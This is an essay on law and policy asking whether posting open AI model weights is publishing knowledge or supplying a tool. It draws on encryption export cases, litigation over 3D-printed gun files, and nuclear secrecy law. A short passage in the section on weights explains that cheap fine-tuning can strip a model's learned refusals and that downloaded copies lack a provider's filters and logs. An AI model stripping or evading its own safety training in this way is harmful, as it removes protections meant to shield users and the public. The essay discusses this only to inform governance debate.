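# Open model weights and the line between regulating knowledge and regulating use

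## What the split is and why model weights strain it

The knowledge-use split is the policy of leaving research and publication free while regulating what people do with the results. Most democracies follow it most of the time, usually without naming it. For example, any shop may sell anyone a chemistry textbook that explains why some nitrogen compounds release so much energy so quickly, but governments license explosives manufacturers, restrict the sale of some ingredients and prosecute people who build bombs. The same page is useful to a mining engineer, a student and a bomber, and the authorities step in only when one of them starts to act on it.

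The policy works partly because people who read a textbook still have a lot of work to do before they can act on it. They have to understand the chapter, find materials, acquire some skill and avoid injuring themselves. Each stage gives police, regulators or suppliers a chance to intervene, so a government can leave the reading unregulated.

Artificial intelligence (AI) has produced a kind of publication in which much of that labour is already done. The core of a trained AI model is a file of numbers called its weights. Some developers keep this file on their own servers, while others post it for anyone to download. Anyone who downloads it can run a working copy of the model with some standard software and suitable hardware. Legal scholars, AI researchers and governments disagree about whether posting such a file is publishing knowledge or supplying a machine.

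### Why governments leave knowledge alone

The oldest reason for regulating use rather than knowledge is liberty. Until 1695 the English authorities licensed every press and printer, and nobody could publish without prior approval from state or church, according to the Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Freedom of Expression in the United States*. American press freedom began largely as a rejection of that system. A government with the power to vet books for danger can also use it to suppress dissent, and outsiders cannot easily tell which it is doing.

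Publication also exposes mistakes, because other people can only correct results they can see. This argument applies at least partly to AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to produce, says that releasing weights lets more people test a model and look for flaws, but does not guarantee that they will find them.

Open science also has economic benefits. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) cite a European Commission study that valued open science at €65–95 billion a year to the EU economy, and an econometric study estimating that open-source software adds about 2.2% to national output in the long run. Neither study measured AI models. Özcan and colleagues offer the figures as parallels because direct studies are scarce, so the figures are much stronger evidence for openness in general than for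 open weights.

Finally, nobody can take back a fact that a thousand people have learned, and a ban on knowledge already in circulation mostly restricts the people who obey bans. But if facts can't be taken back, control over dangerous information can only work before it is first published, which is when governments should keep out according to the liberty argument. This conflict seldom matters with textbooks, because readers still have to do more work before they can use what they learn to cause harm.

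### What weights are and how people use them

Nearly all current general-purpose models are neural networks, which consist of layers of small calculating units, with connections running from each layer to the next. Each connection has a strength, expressed as a number called a weight. A unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by the weight of that connection, adds up the products, applies a simple fixed rule to the total and passes on the result. If the incoming numbers are 2 and 3 and the weights are 0.5 and −1, the total is 1 − 3 = −2. A large model repeats this calculation with billions of weights. A file of 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, is 140 gigabytes.

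Training sets the numbers. They start out more or less random. For a language model, the training software feeds in a stretch of text, lets the network predict what comes next, and measures how far off the prediction was. For every weight it then works out whether a slight increase would make the error larger or smaller, and nudges the weight the helpful way:

new weight = old weight − (step size × change in error per unit change in that weight)

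The software repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. According to Bengio and colleagues, this first stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Engineers choose the data, the network's layout (its architecture) and the procedure, but not the weights, and they could not say what most of the weights are for.

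In a second stage, called post-training, developers continue training the model on more carefully selected material. They give it examples of good answers or reward the answers that people prefer, which turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some requests.

Running a trained model, which is called inference, requires the weights, the architecture, inference code to carry out the multiplications, and suitable chips. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, in *Untangling AI Openness*, compare the architecture to a building's blueprint and the weights to the furniture, which shows how people use the building. They describe weights as a store of "compressed knowledge". Commercial products add standing instructions that the user may never see, filters that check requests and answers, and logs of what happened. None of these are in the weights file, so a downloaded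 copy has whatever restraint training built into the weights, but no filters or logs unless the person running it adds them.

Fine-tuning resumes training from the finished weights, usually with a much smaller set of examples. It produces another file of numbers, mostly close to the old ones, but the model behaves differently. Fine-tuning can be very cheap. Bengio and colleagues report a figure of about $10,000 for fine-tuning a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, excluding the cost of pre-training. People fine-tune models to handle minority languages, draft legal documents or take medical notes. They can also remove a model's refusals this way, because refusals are learned patterns in the weights like any other. This sometimes happens by accident. Özcan and colleagues point to research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training while adapting it for something harmless.

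### Source code, object code and weights

Lawyers have argued about software for decades, so they tend to ask whether weights are more like source code or object code. A programmer writes source code in a language such as Python. For many languages, a program called a compiler then translates it into object code, the ones and zeros that a processor executes. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, compares the source code of a toy model with a list of weights. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the code, but even a skilled engineer learns nothing from reading the weights.

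| | Where it comes from | Who can read it | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | A programmer writes it | Programmers, and patient amateurs | Explains a method to people; also runs, once software has translated it |
| Object code | A compiler makes it from source code | Specialists, with effort and rarely | Makes a processor carry out the program |
| Weights | Training makes them from data | Nobody by eye; researchers can run or analyse them | Fix what the inference code computes from a given input |

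Rozenshtein groups weights with object code, which American judges had distinguished from source code in litigation over encryption software. This seems right as a description of how most people use weights, but the match is imperfect. Object code normally comes from source code that somebody wrote and could publish instead. Weights have no such source text. The nearest equivalent is the training code plus the data, and a reader given both would still have to pay to repeat the training run. Weights also aren't instructions in the strict sense, because the instructions are in the inference code and the weights are the numbers it works on. Rozenshtein considers a version of this objection, that weights are scientific data like the raw output of a seismograph, and replies that people mainly use them to make a computer do something and seldom to describe the world.

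### Five forms of one model

Suppose a company trains a model that is unusually good at chemistry. It can write a paper about the model, publish the training code, post the weights, sell access over the internet, or pass on an answer the model produced. The capability behind all five is the same, but the knowledge-use split treats them very differently.

The paper is clearly knowledge. It describes the design, the data and the test results so that other people can understand and criticise them. A reader who wants the capability still has to find chips, data and money, just as a textbook reader has to find the means to apply what the book teaches, though at greater expense.

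Training code is a slightly less pure example of knowledge, because people can run it as well as learn from it. It produces nothing of interest on its own. With data and enough computing power, outsiders can use it to replicate and check the original results, a benefit that Nobel and colleagues stress. Anyone who has the code still has to do most of the work of putting that knowledge to use.

Hosted access looks like a service. The company keeps the weights, and customers send prompts through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The company can screen requests, keep records, fix a fault for every customer at once and close an account. Some providers let customers fine-tune a model without giving them the weights. Regulators have long experience with services like this, where they can locate the supplier, there is a stream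 of transactions, and customers can lose access.

A single output, such as a paragraph explaining why nitrates are unstable, reads like a page of the textbook, but its legal status is in dispute. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that the US Constitution protects outputs because Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and because companies make expressive choices when they shape a model. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), in *Intentionally Unintentional*, argue that a model has no intentions, so its output is not speech and users have no speech right to receive it. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, take a middle position: the law probably protects what people create with a model as a tool, but gives the model no rights of its own. Outputs in bulk raise a further difficulty because developers can use them to train a "student" model on the answers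 of a stronger "teacher", a method called distillation. A large enough collection of answers can therefore carry over some of the capability that produced them.

Downloadable weights are the hard case because they resemble both a publication and a hosted service. People often call models released this way "open source", but "open-weight" is more accurate because most developers withhold the training data and code. Like a publication, the file is static, costs almost nothing to copy, and often appears online alongside a paper, and researchers study it. But it also lets the downloader do what a customer of the hosted service can do. They can put as many questions as they like to the chemistry model and get answers as good as those the company sells, without a supplier who could refuse or keep a record.

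The main strain on the split is that weights can transfer a capability without transferring any understanding. A person who uses a textbook to make something has to learn how, but a person who downloads the chemistry model can get chemical problems solved and may know no chemistry before or after. How much this matters depends on the task. Making a compound still requires finding materials and a laboratory. For tasks that happen entirely on a computer, such as writing malicious software, far fewer obstacles remain after the download.

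Scholars have drawn opposite conclusions from these facts. In *Securing the Weights*, Trevino and Nikolich (2026) treat weights as functional parameters and their release as conduct, and they consider the status of a model's outputs a separate question. Paradis (2024) argues that lawmakers' focus on the models themselves raises urgent free-speech questions, at least for models that work in language.

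### Prior restraint and the levels of scrutiny

Much of this argument uses the vocabulary of the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which bars laws "abridging the freedom of speech". The two parts of that vocabulary that matter here concern when the government acts and how good its reasons must be.

A prior restraint is a rule that stops speech before anyone makes it, for example by requiring a licence to publish. The First Amendment Encyclopedia traces the modern American doctrine to two Supreme Court cases. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Court struck down a state law used to silence a newspaper. In the Pentagon Papers case (1971), it let two newspapers print secret documents about the Vietnam War. The presumption against prior restraints is strong but not absolute, and it leaves governments free to prosecute or sue publishers afterwards, as the knowledge-use split would have them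 do.

Mark and Scher, who favour restricting the release of dangerous models, think the government would find it very hard to stop a research paper and much easier to stop the release of model weights, even if developers needed permission for both. If officials classified AI research as secret, they argue, courts would see a "classic" prior restraint and allow it only against a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. A licensing scheme for releasing models would be an "administrative" restraint, which they expect courts to permit if the procedure is sound.

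The level of scrutiny is the test that a law restricting speech must pass. *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) gives the usual definitions. Under strict scrutiny, the government must prove that the law is the least speech-restrictive means of serving a compelling interest. Under intermediate scrutiny, it must prove that the law is not substantially broader than necessary to serve an important interest. Courts normally apply strict scrutiny to laws that target speech for its content, and often apply intermediate scrutiny to laws that burden speech only incidentally. A law that touches no protected speech needs only a reasonable connection to a legitimate purpose.

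The test a court applies can decide whether a law survives. In *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court considered a Texas law that makes pornographic websites check their visitors' ages. The trial judge applied strict scrutiny and blocked the law. The appeals court applied the most lenient test and let it stand. The Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld it, remarking that strict scrutiny works only if almost no law survives it. A rule on releasing model weights would raise a similar dispute over which test applies. Defenders would say the rule regulates a functional object and affects expression only incidentally, if at all, while opponents would say it singles out files for what people can learn from them.

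A legislature also cannot settle the matter by calling what it regulates "conduct". In March 2026, in *Chiles v. Salazar*, the Court held that Colorado's ban on conversion therapy for minors regulated speech when applied to therapy that consists only of talking. *Conversion Therapy Bans, as Applied to Talk Therapy, Regulate Speech* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) quotes the central point, that a law regulating the content of speech faces searching review even if it "mostly regulates non-expressive conduct". The ruling helps opponents of a weights rule only if they first persuade a court that the file, or the act of sharing it, has content in the relevant sense.

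### Three senses of "survive"

People who ask whether the knowledge-use split can survive open-weight models may mean the split as a legal category, a rule or a principle, and the answer could differ for each.

The split survives as a legal category if courts and regulators can still classify activities as publication or use and attach consequences to that classification. It would survive whichever side a judge put weights on. It would be weaker if judges had to decide separately for every model, or if legislatures wrote rules for weights under which the classification made no difference. The evidence here is mostly statutes, regulations and rulings.

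The split could be clear in law and still fail in practice, because enforcing it depends on facts that no court controls. If the law treated the release of weights as publication, allowed it and punished only misuse, someone would have to detect the misuse, trace it and stop it in time, even though the model would be running on a private computer and the developer could not recall the file. Governments could still intervene at some of the old points, such as the sale of dangerous ingredients, but would lose others.

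The split depends on the reasons for it, and those reasons do not all apply to weights in the same way. The worry about official censors applies to any licensing system, including one for models. The arguments from error correction and open science apply to the extent that people study weights and build on them. The fact that a release cannot be recalled was once a reason for leaving knowledge alone, but for weights it is a reason for caution before release. Someone can therefore consistently defend the freedom of research without reservation and deny that posting a capable model is an exercise of it. Someone can also consistently accept that posting weights is publishing and hold that the freedom to publish should give way for a sufficiently dangerous model.

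## Encryption code and gun files: earlier texts that worked as tools

American courts dealt with files that are both text and tool long before anyone posted model weights. In the 1990s the disputes were over source code for encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Since 2013 they have been over designs for 3D-printable guns. In both cases officials said they were controlling the supply of a dangerous tool, and the publishers said they were sharing information.

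### The book and the disk

For most of its history, cryptography was used mainly by governments and armies. Until 1996 the US State Department treated strong encryption software as a munition under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, so sending it abroad required an arms-export licence. Americans could use any encryption at home. William Lowell, a State Department official, explained the policy in a court declaration, saying that if encryption products spread, foreign militaries, terrorists and drug smugglers would find it easier to hide their messages from American intelligence. The harm would come from how foreigners used the software, but officials could not control that, so they tried to control the supply of files.

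In 1994 Philip Karn, an engineer, tested the limits of this policy by asking the State Department whether he needed a licence to export Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, which prints the source code of several encryption programs. The department said he did not, because the book was in the public domain, but that this answer did not cover the source code disks that readers could get from Schneier. A week later Karn asked about a disk of source code. The department rejected his appeal in June 1995 and confirmed that the disk was a "defense article" on the US Munitions List (U.S. State Department, 1995).

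Karn sued. The government's lawyers argued that the book held "mere information", while the disk held working software. Karn replied that the two contained the same code and had no significant functional difference. Richey (1996), in *Karn v. US Dept. of State*, ruled for the government. He assumed that the First Amendment covered the code but applied intermediate scrutiny, because he thought the department objected to what the disk would let foreigners do, not to the ideas on it. While Karn's appeal was pending, the President moved the controls to another department, and in 1997 the appeals court sent the case back without deciding whether the government could treat the book and the disk differently.

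Both sides were partly right. Someone with the book had to type in or scan the code and then find the errors, while someone with the disk only had to compile it. But this obstacle was weaker than it looked, because the work only had to be done once. The publisher of the encryption program PGP legally exported its source code as printed books. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the thousands of pages and rebuilt the working program, so nobody else had to.

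In November 1996 President Clinton announced that export regulation of civilian encryption would move to the Commerce Department, which administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) for products with both civilian and military uses. Government lawyers later wrote in *Defs.' Opposition to Pls' Motion for Summary Judgment* that the new rules kept largely the same licensing policy. The rules also wrote the difference between print and disk into the regulations, exempting printed source code but not the same code on a floppy disk or CD-ROM, though Commerce reserved the right to control print that a scanner could easily read. Posting code on a website counted as exporting it unless the publisher took precautions to stop transfers abroad.

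### Bernstein and the licence to publish

People often credit Daniel Bernstein's lawsuit with establishing that code is speech. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle. He wrote it up as a paper with equations, as two programs in C, and later as English instructions that restated the programs almost word for word. The State Department told him he needed a licence for all of them. He sued in February 1995, and that June the department conceded that the paper needed no licence but still required one for the programs and the instructions. For a time, the government treated English sentences as a munition, apparently because a programmer could follow them mechanically.

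The trial judge, Patel, ruled for Bernstein in 1996, holding first that source code is speech and then that the State Department's rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. In 1997 she ruled the same way on the Commerce Department's new rules. The government appealed, and in May 1999 an appeals panel upheld her decision by two votes to one.

In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, Fletcher (1999), writing for the majority, first had to decide whether encryption source code is expression. She relied on sworn statements from cryptographers, who explained that descriptions in English or general mathematics leave out details that a method's security depends on. They therefore write the method in source code, which colleagues compile and try to break. Fletcher compared this use of source code to economists' use of graphs.

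The government did not seriously deny any of this. It argued that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can make a computer act without telling the user anything, and that the rules targeted only this function. Fletcher replied that, under this argument, "one drop" of functionality would cancel all constitutional protection. She pointed out that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and that the government's reasoning would then let officials require a license to talk. Her example is a strong objection to a rule that any function removes protection, but it does not settle how much weight function should carry.

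The regulations failed because of their procedure. Commerce officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, and the rules gave them no more specific guidance. They had 90 days to decide, but could refer an application to the President, who had no deadline. Applicants could not challenge a refusal in court. Under Supreme Court precedent, a licensing scheme for speech needs a short, fixed time limit and prompt judicial review, and the censor must go to court and prove its case. Fletcher found that the Commerce rules failed these requirements. A scheme with clear criteria, deadlines and access to a judge might have survived. Mark and Scher expect courts to allow roughly this kind of licensing for AI models.

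Fletcher stressed that the ruling was narrow. She wrote that much software is surely not expressive, gave no opinion on object code because nobody had submitted evidence about it, and did not decide between strict and intermediate scrutiny. Judge Bright joined her opinion but added that encryption code also controls computers, and in that respect "does not command protection". Judge Nelson, dissenting, thought that encryption source code is basically a tool for building encryption machines, even if academics also use it in other ways.

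The opinion lasted less than five months. On 30 September 1999 the court's chief judge, Hug, withdrew it and ordered a rehearing before a larger panel (Hug, 1999, *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*). The rehearing never took place. The government loosened its rules, and in April 2000 the appeals court sent the case back to Patel (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*). Bernstein thought the new rules were still too burdensome and continued his challenge.

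At a hearing in October 2002 the government's lawyer, Tony Coppolino, promised not to enforce several parts of the new rules. For example, researchers working together at conferences would not have to email the authorities every time they changed an algorithm. In 2003 Patel ruled for the government without deciding whether the rules were constitutional. She wrote that Bernstein could come back if he ever faced a "concrete threat of enforcement". *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003), a blog post that reprints the press release, accuses the government of easing its rules whenever a court seemed likely to strike them down.

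Bernstein therefore got most of what he wanted in practice but left no binding appeals precedent. A federal appeals court's published rulings normally bind the lower courts in its region, but this opinion was withdrawn, so no court has to follow it. Lawyers still cite Fletcher's reasoning because it is careful.

### Junger, Corley and the weight of function

Peter Junger, who taught a computer law course in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. The Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook containing such code, but would need a licence to export it electronically. The trial judge held that encryption source code was not expressive enough for First Amendment protection. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, disagreed in 2000.

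Martin, the court's chief judge, held that source code is protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. He compared it to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. Fletcher's opinion had depended on evidence of how cryptographers use code. Martin went further, finding it enough that programmers can communicate in source code generally.

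*Junger v. Daley* still leaves plenty of room for regulation. Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to restrictions on code, and they consider what the code can do when weighing the government's reasons. The appeals court sent the case back for the trial judge to apply that test, without saying whether the old or the amended rules would pass. The ruling is still binding in its circuit on whether source code is protected, but it did not strike down any restriction.

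The court in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) did apply intermediate scrutiny. Film companies had scrambled DVDs to prevent copying, and programmers wrote software to unscramble them. Eric Corley, who published a hacker magazine, posted the software online in both source and object code. The studios sued under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans distributing tools for defeating such protection. Corley argued that the ban violated his freedom of speech.

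The appeals court for the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, accepted that both forms of the program could be speech when one programmer sends them to another, because a skilled person can get information from either. It then upheld the ban under intermediate scrutiny. In its view, the law applied to the program because it could make a computer unlock a DVD, and that ability is not speech. The court distinguished what the file communicates from what it does, and let Congress regulate what it does even though Corley could not post the file without doing both. The ruling is still good law in that circuit.

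*Corley* also differs from *Bernstein* because the copyright law did not require anyone to apply to an official before publishing. Congress had banned a defined kind of tool, and a judge decided whether Corley's program was one. A publisher is more likely to win a challenge to a vague licensing system than to a clear prohibition, even if the prohibition blocks more publishing.

### The published exclusion and its first exception

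Most published software never needed this litigation, because section 734.7 of the EAR takes unclassified technology and software out of export control once someone has made it available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Libraries, open conferences, subscriptions that anyone can buy and public websites all count. So does submitting a manuscript to a journal that will make it public if accepted. This provision, called the published exclusion, writes the split between knowledge and use into regulation. The results can look odd, since a company may need a licence to send a technical document to a customer in China but not to post the same document on a public website.

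In the 1990s, the export rules that Fletcher reviewed denied encryption software the exceptions that other software had for publication, fundamental research, teaching and availability from foreign suppliers. Even if Bernstein published his code worldwide, it would still be a controlled export, so he had to go to court.

In January 2000 the Commerce Department allowed anyone to post encryption source code without a licence or a review, provided they sent the government a copy or the web address by the time they posted it. Publishers could not knowingly send the code to a few embargoed countries, but putting it on a website open to everybody did not count as doing so. Later that year the department extended these terms to object code compiled from such source code.

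A duty to notify is much lighter than a licence, because the official who receives the notice has no power to refuse. Bernstein's lawyers still objected, writing to the government that researchers had to notify both the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency if they published code electronically, but not if they published it on paper. The rules still treated printed and electronic code differently, though electronic publishers now only had to send an email.

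Later amendments moved published encryption source code outside the EAR once the publisher had sent the notice. Since 2021 Commerce has required the notice only for "non-standard" cryptography, which roughly means methods that no recognised standards body has approved and nobody has otherwise published. Section 734.7 still sets special terms for encryption. For example, published object code is free of control only if the matching source code is also published and meets those terms.

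### Files that are ready for the machine

Defense Distributed, a Texas company that promotes gun rights, began posting files for making guns in 2012. The best known were for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol without a serial number. In May 2013 the State Department told the company to take its files down because posting them might amount to exporting arms without a licence. The company complied, then sued in 2015. In 2016 an appeals court refused to suspend the rules while the case continued, because it found that the risk to national security outweighed the company's temporary loss. It did not decide whether the files were speech. In 2018 the State Department settled and agreed to let the company publish, but a group of states quickly won a court order that stopped the change from taking effect.

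In 2020 the government moved most non-military firearms from the State Department's list to Commerce's. Commerce's exclusion for published material would have freed any gun file from control as soon as someone posted it, so Commerce added paragraph (c) to section 734.7. Under that paragraph, software or technology for producing a firearm, or its frame or receiver (the part that houses the firing mechanism), remains controlled even after it is posted online if it is in an electronic format and "ready for insertion" into a 3D printer, a computer-controlled machine tool or similar equipment. States opposed to the move won an injunction that kept the files on the State Department's list until 2021, when an appeals court held that judges had no power to review the decision.

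The paragraph applies only to files that will make a machine produce the gun or its central part. It does not cover a gunsmithing manual, a written description of the Liberator or an argument for printing one.

It is less obvious when a file becomes ready to use. The rule gives two formats as examples. G-code lists the movements a tool carries out. AMF describes an object's shape, which ordinary printing software must slice into layers and convert into movements before the printer can start. Commerce evidently counts a file as ready if common software can finish the conversion without any skill or judgment from the user. That is a sensible way to measure danger, but it makes readiness depend on the available software and equipment as well as on the file.

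### New Jersey's law and the Third Circuit

New Jersey went further than the federal government. In July 2018 its attorney general ordered Defense Distributed to stop publishing gun files for use by the state's residents. In November the legislature made it a crime to print a gun or gun part without being a registered or licensed manufacturer. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) recounts that the legislature also made it a crime to distribute to anyone without such a licence digital instructions that could program a 3D printer to make a gun or gun part.

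Had New Jersey followed the split between knowledge and use, it would have created only the first crime. The second restricts distributing files, but only to people who may not lawfully print a gun. It also covers files at an earlier stage of production than the federal rule does, because it names computer-aided design files and applies to files that someone "may" use to program a printer, whether or not they are ready to go straight into one.

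Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group whose members wanted the files, challenged the state's actions. In 2023 a trial judge in New Jersey dismissed the case because the plaintiffs had not explained enough about the files for the court to tell whether the files were expressive. The plaintiffs declined the judge's offer to let them rewrite the complaint.

The Third Circuit appeals court, which covers New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, upheld the dismissal on 12 February 2026. Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, wrote for all three judges that the First Amendment can cover computer code but does not do so automatically. Anyone seeking protection must show that the particular use of the code that the law restricts communicates ideas. Code with no expressive purpose, use or intent gets no First Amendment protection,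 so a law restricting it need not pass even intermediate scrutiny.

Krause rejected the comparison with a musical score, reasoning that playing music is always expressive, whereas code can make something happen that expresses nothing. She added that an act isn't speech just because it could teach somebody something. She borrowed the legal scholar Orin Kerr's example that robbing a bank is an excellent way to show someone how to rob one. She also compared code to aeronautical charts, which other courts have treated as products because pilots rely on them much as they rely on a compass.

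Krause told courts to look at the facts of each case instead of applying a general rule. They should consider whether the material is source or object code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for, and what it communicates, if anything. This is a sensible list of factors, but it gives a programmer little idea of how a court will rule. The same file might be speech when an engineer sends it to a colleague for criticism, but not when a customer downloads it to run. The approach also puts the initial burden on the publisher, which is perhaps the biggest practical change.

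The plaintiffs tried to avoid this inquiry by arguing that the files are information and that the Supreme Court treats sharing information as speech. Krause read the precedents more narrowly and thought they did not establish that every store of information is speech. In one, about a secretly recorded telephone call, the recording was itself a conversation on a public issue. In another, about selling data on doctors' prescriptions, the Court objected to a state suppressing marketing messages it disliked. Anyone who wants protection for files that nobody can read will have to answer this part of the opinion.

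Defense Distributed also argued that the law was vague. It said nobody can know which files "may be used" to program a printer, because a file useful to one programmer is useless to another. Judge Krause replied that the test is whether a file is able to program a printer to make a gun or gun part, and that juries routinely decide such technical questions. A legislature in her circuit can therefore define a forbidden file by what it enables a machine to do, at least if the definition also limits the type of file.

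She did not decide whether gun files are speech. The complaint listed plain-text notes about gun laws alongside design formats, and did not say which technical files were ready for a printer or what any of them conveyed. It alleged that every file had scientific, artistic and political value "in the abstract", which she rejected as a bare conclusion. The court also did not reach the question of what level of scrutiny to apply.

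The Third Circuit refused to rehear the case in April 2026, and in August the plaintiffs asked the Supreme Court to take it. In its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), Defense Distributed says the circuits disagree about when a judge should consider what code does. Under *Junger*, a judge first accepts that code is speech and then considers its function when weighing the government's reasons, while in the Third Circuit function can end the case before the government has to give any reasons. The company also says that the files execute nothing by themselves, and that making a gun from them takes further software, hardware, materials and human judgment.

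The circuits do disagree, and Krause openly rejected *Junger*'s reasoning, but this may be a poor case for settling the disagreement. The first of two faults she found in the complaint was that it did not identify which files the New Jersey law restricts, which would have been a problem even in the Sixth Circuit. New Jersey at first chose not to answer the petition, and in late September the Supreme Court asked it to. The justices ordinarily request a response before taking a case, but a request does not mean they will take it. The docket in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026) ends with the state's brief in opposition, filed on 25 November, so the Third Circuit's ruling stands for now.

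Meanwhile the company is publishing files again, with more restrictions. According to Krause's account of the complaint, its website screens visitors, sends files through encrypted transfers, and refuses anyone outside the United States, as well as anyone in New Jersey who lacks a federal firearms licence. Anyone could download the files before these checks, and the company still cannot control what an approved customer does with a copy.

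### What readiness can and cannot settle

The appeals courts that ruled on whether code is speech agreed that at least some code can be. None held that this prevents the government from regulating what code does, and none of their rulings that still stand struck down a restriction on code. The slogan "code is speech" is accurate but incomplete, and publishers have often needed looser regulations, or officials' promises not to enforce existing ones, to get what they wanted.

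The courts agreed much less on when function matters. In the Third Circuit, a file's function can decide whether the First Amendment applies at all, while in the Second and Sixth it affects how strong the government's reasons must be. A developer who posts a file nationwide could face either approach, depending on where the lawsuit is heard. Whether any of these rulings extends to model weights is still in dispute.

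Regulators often decided what to restrict by asking how much work remained between receiving a file and using it. A printed code listing needed no licence, but a disk of the same code did. Similarly, a drawing of a gun part is unrestricted, but a file that a printer can use is not. Officials applying this test can consider what an ordinary recipient would still have to do, without judging whether the text contains dangerous ideas. Textbooks are left alone for a similar reason.

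The weakness is that other people keep reducing the work needed before a text can be used. Scanners reduced it for printed code, and slicing software reduces it for gun designs. An unchanged file can become ready for use years after its release because somebody else has written a better converter.

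## Nuclear secrets and dangerous biology: where research itself was restricted

The disputes over encryption and guns involved files that a machine could use almost immediately. Governments have also restricted explanations of nuclear weapons and dangerous germs, which no machine can run and only experts can use.

### Physicists who censored themselves

Physicists started nuclear secrecy before any government asked them to. After chemists in Berlin split the uranium nucleus in December 1938, many physicists realised that a bomb might be possible. In February 1939 Leo Szilard, a refugee at Columbia University, began urging colleagues to hold back results that might help Nazi Germany. He failed that year, partly because he could not reach an agreement with the leading French group.

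By June 1940, American researchers still submitted their papers on fission, but a committee under the physicist Gregory Breit read them and sent the sensitive ones only to a few researchers. Journals would print those papers later with the original date, so that the authors kept credit for their discoveries.

*Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a history of the American rules, gives an example of why secrecy may have mattered. American scientists withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, but could never get enough of it. However, the secrecy was imperfect. A Berkeley team published a paper that hinted at the use of plutonium, and the British embassy protested. A Soviet scientist noticed how little the Americans were publishing on the atomic nucleus and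 concluded that they had made the subject secret.

The system depended on a small field whose members mostly feared the same enemy, and on journal editors who cooperated.

### Secret from the moment it exists

After the war Congress replaced this voluntary system with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which it rewrote in 1954. The act created a category called restricted data. It covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on producing materials such as enriched uranium and plutonium, and on using those materials to generate energy, except data the government has declassified.

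Restricted data is secret as soon as someone produces it, whereas ordinary government information becomes secret only when an official classifies it. Specialists call restricted data "born classified", and officials decide only whether to release it. The rule applies even to people who have never worked for the government or seen its documents. A physicist who works out a bomb design at home has done nothing illegal, but may not share it with anyone who lacks clearance and in principle might not even be allowed to keep their own notes.

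In practice, officials have softened the rule. Since 1998, only the energy secretary or deputy secretary has been able to declare privately produced information restricted, and must do so personally and in writing. The first such decision, in 2001, concerned a way of separating isotopes with lasers. Research on most new separation methods also stays unclassified until the method shows a reasonable potential to produce useful quantities of nuclear material, an early example of a capability threshold.

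The 1954 rewrite also made it easier to release information. Under the old law, officials could declassify only what would not harm national security, while the new one let them release anything that posed no "undue risk". Even with nuclear knowledge, the government weighed the benefits of openness against the danger. Congress wanted industry to build power stations, and people at the time understood that spreading reactor technology would also help other countries develop nuclear weapons.

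Publishers seldom tested the law. In March 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission asked *Scientific American* to cut several sentences from an article by the physicist Hans Bethe on the hydrogen bomb. The magazine agreed and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed.

### The Progressive and the hydrogen bomb

In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, asked the Department of Energy to check the technical details of an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Officials replied that much of the article was restricted data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The editors refused, arguing that the information was already public and that Americans needed it to judge their government's secrecy, so the government sued.

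In March 1979, Judge Warren issued a preliminary injunction against publication in the case of *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* As far as he knew, no American court had ever stopped a publication in this way. He found that some of the information was public, but that nobody had published an accurate account of how the parts fit together. He largely agreed with the government's argument that facts which are harmless separately can become dangerous once someone assembles them.

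He did not think that Morland's readers could make a bomb. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement," he wrote, because it takes heavy industry and a team of talented scientists. He worried that a medium-sized country might build one faster by avoiding dead ends. He gave the example of French physicists in the 1930s who overlooked that neutrons from one fission could cause more fissions. The point seems elementary now, but nobody noticed the mistake for about a year.

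Morland's article would easily have passed the readiness test that officials applied to encryption code and gun files, since its readers still had nearly all the work to do. Warren restrained it because the possible harm was so great that saving a country some time was enough to justify blocking publication. Readiness therefore can't be the only criterion, since a government may reasonably worry about a text that is far from usable if the eventual use is terrible enough.

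Warren also compared the consequences of the two mistakes he could make. If he wrongly silenced the magazine, a later court could correct him, but if he wrongly let it publish, the result could be nuclear war. This is a serious argument, but a judge who reasons this way can justify almost any restraint by imagining a large enough disaster, even if publication makes that disaster only slightly more likely. Warren admitted that wise and patriotic experts disagreed completely about the danger.

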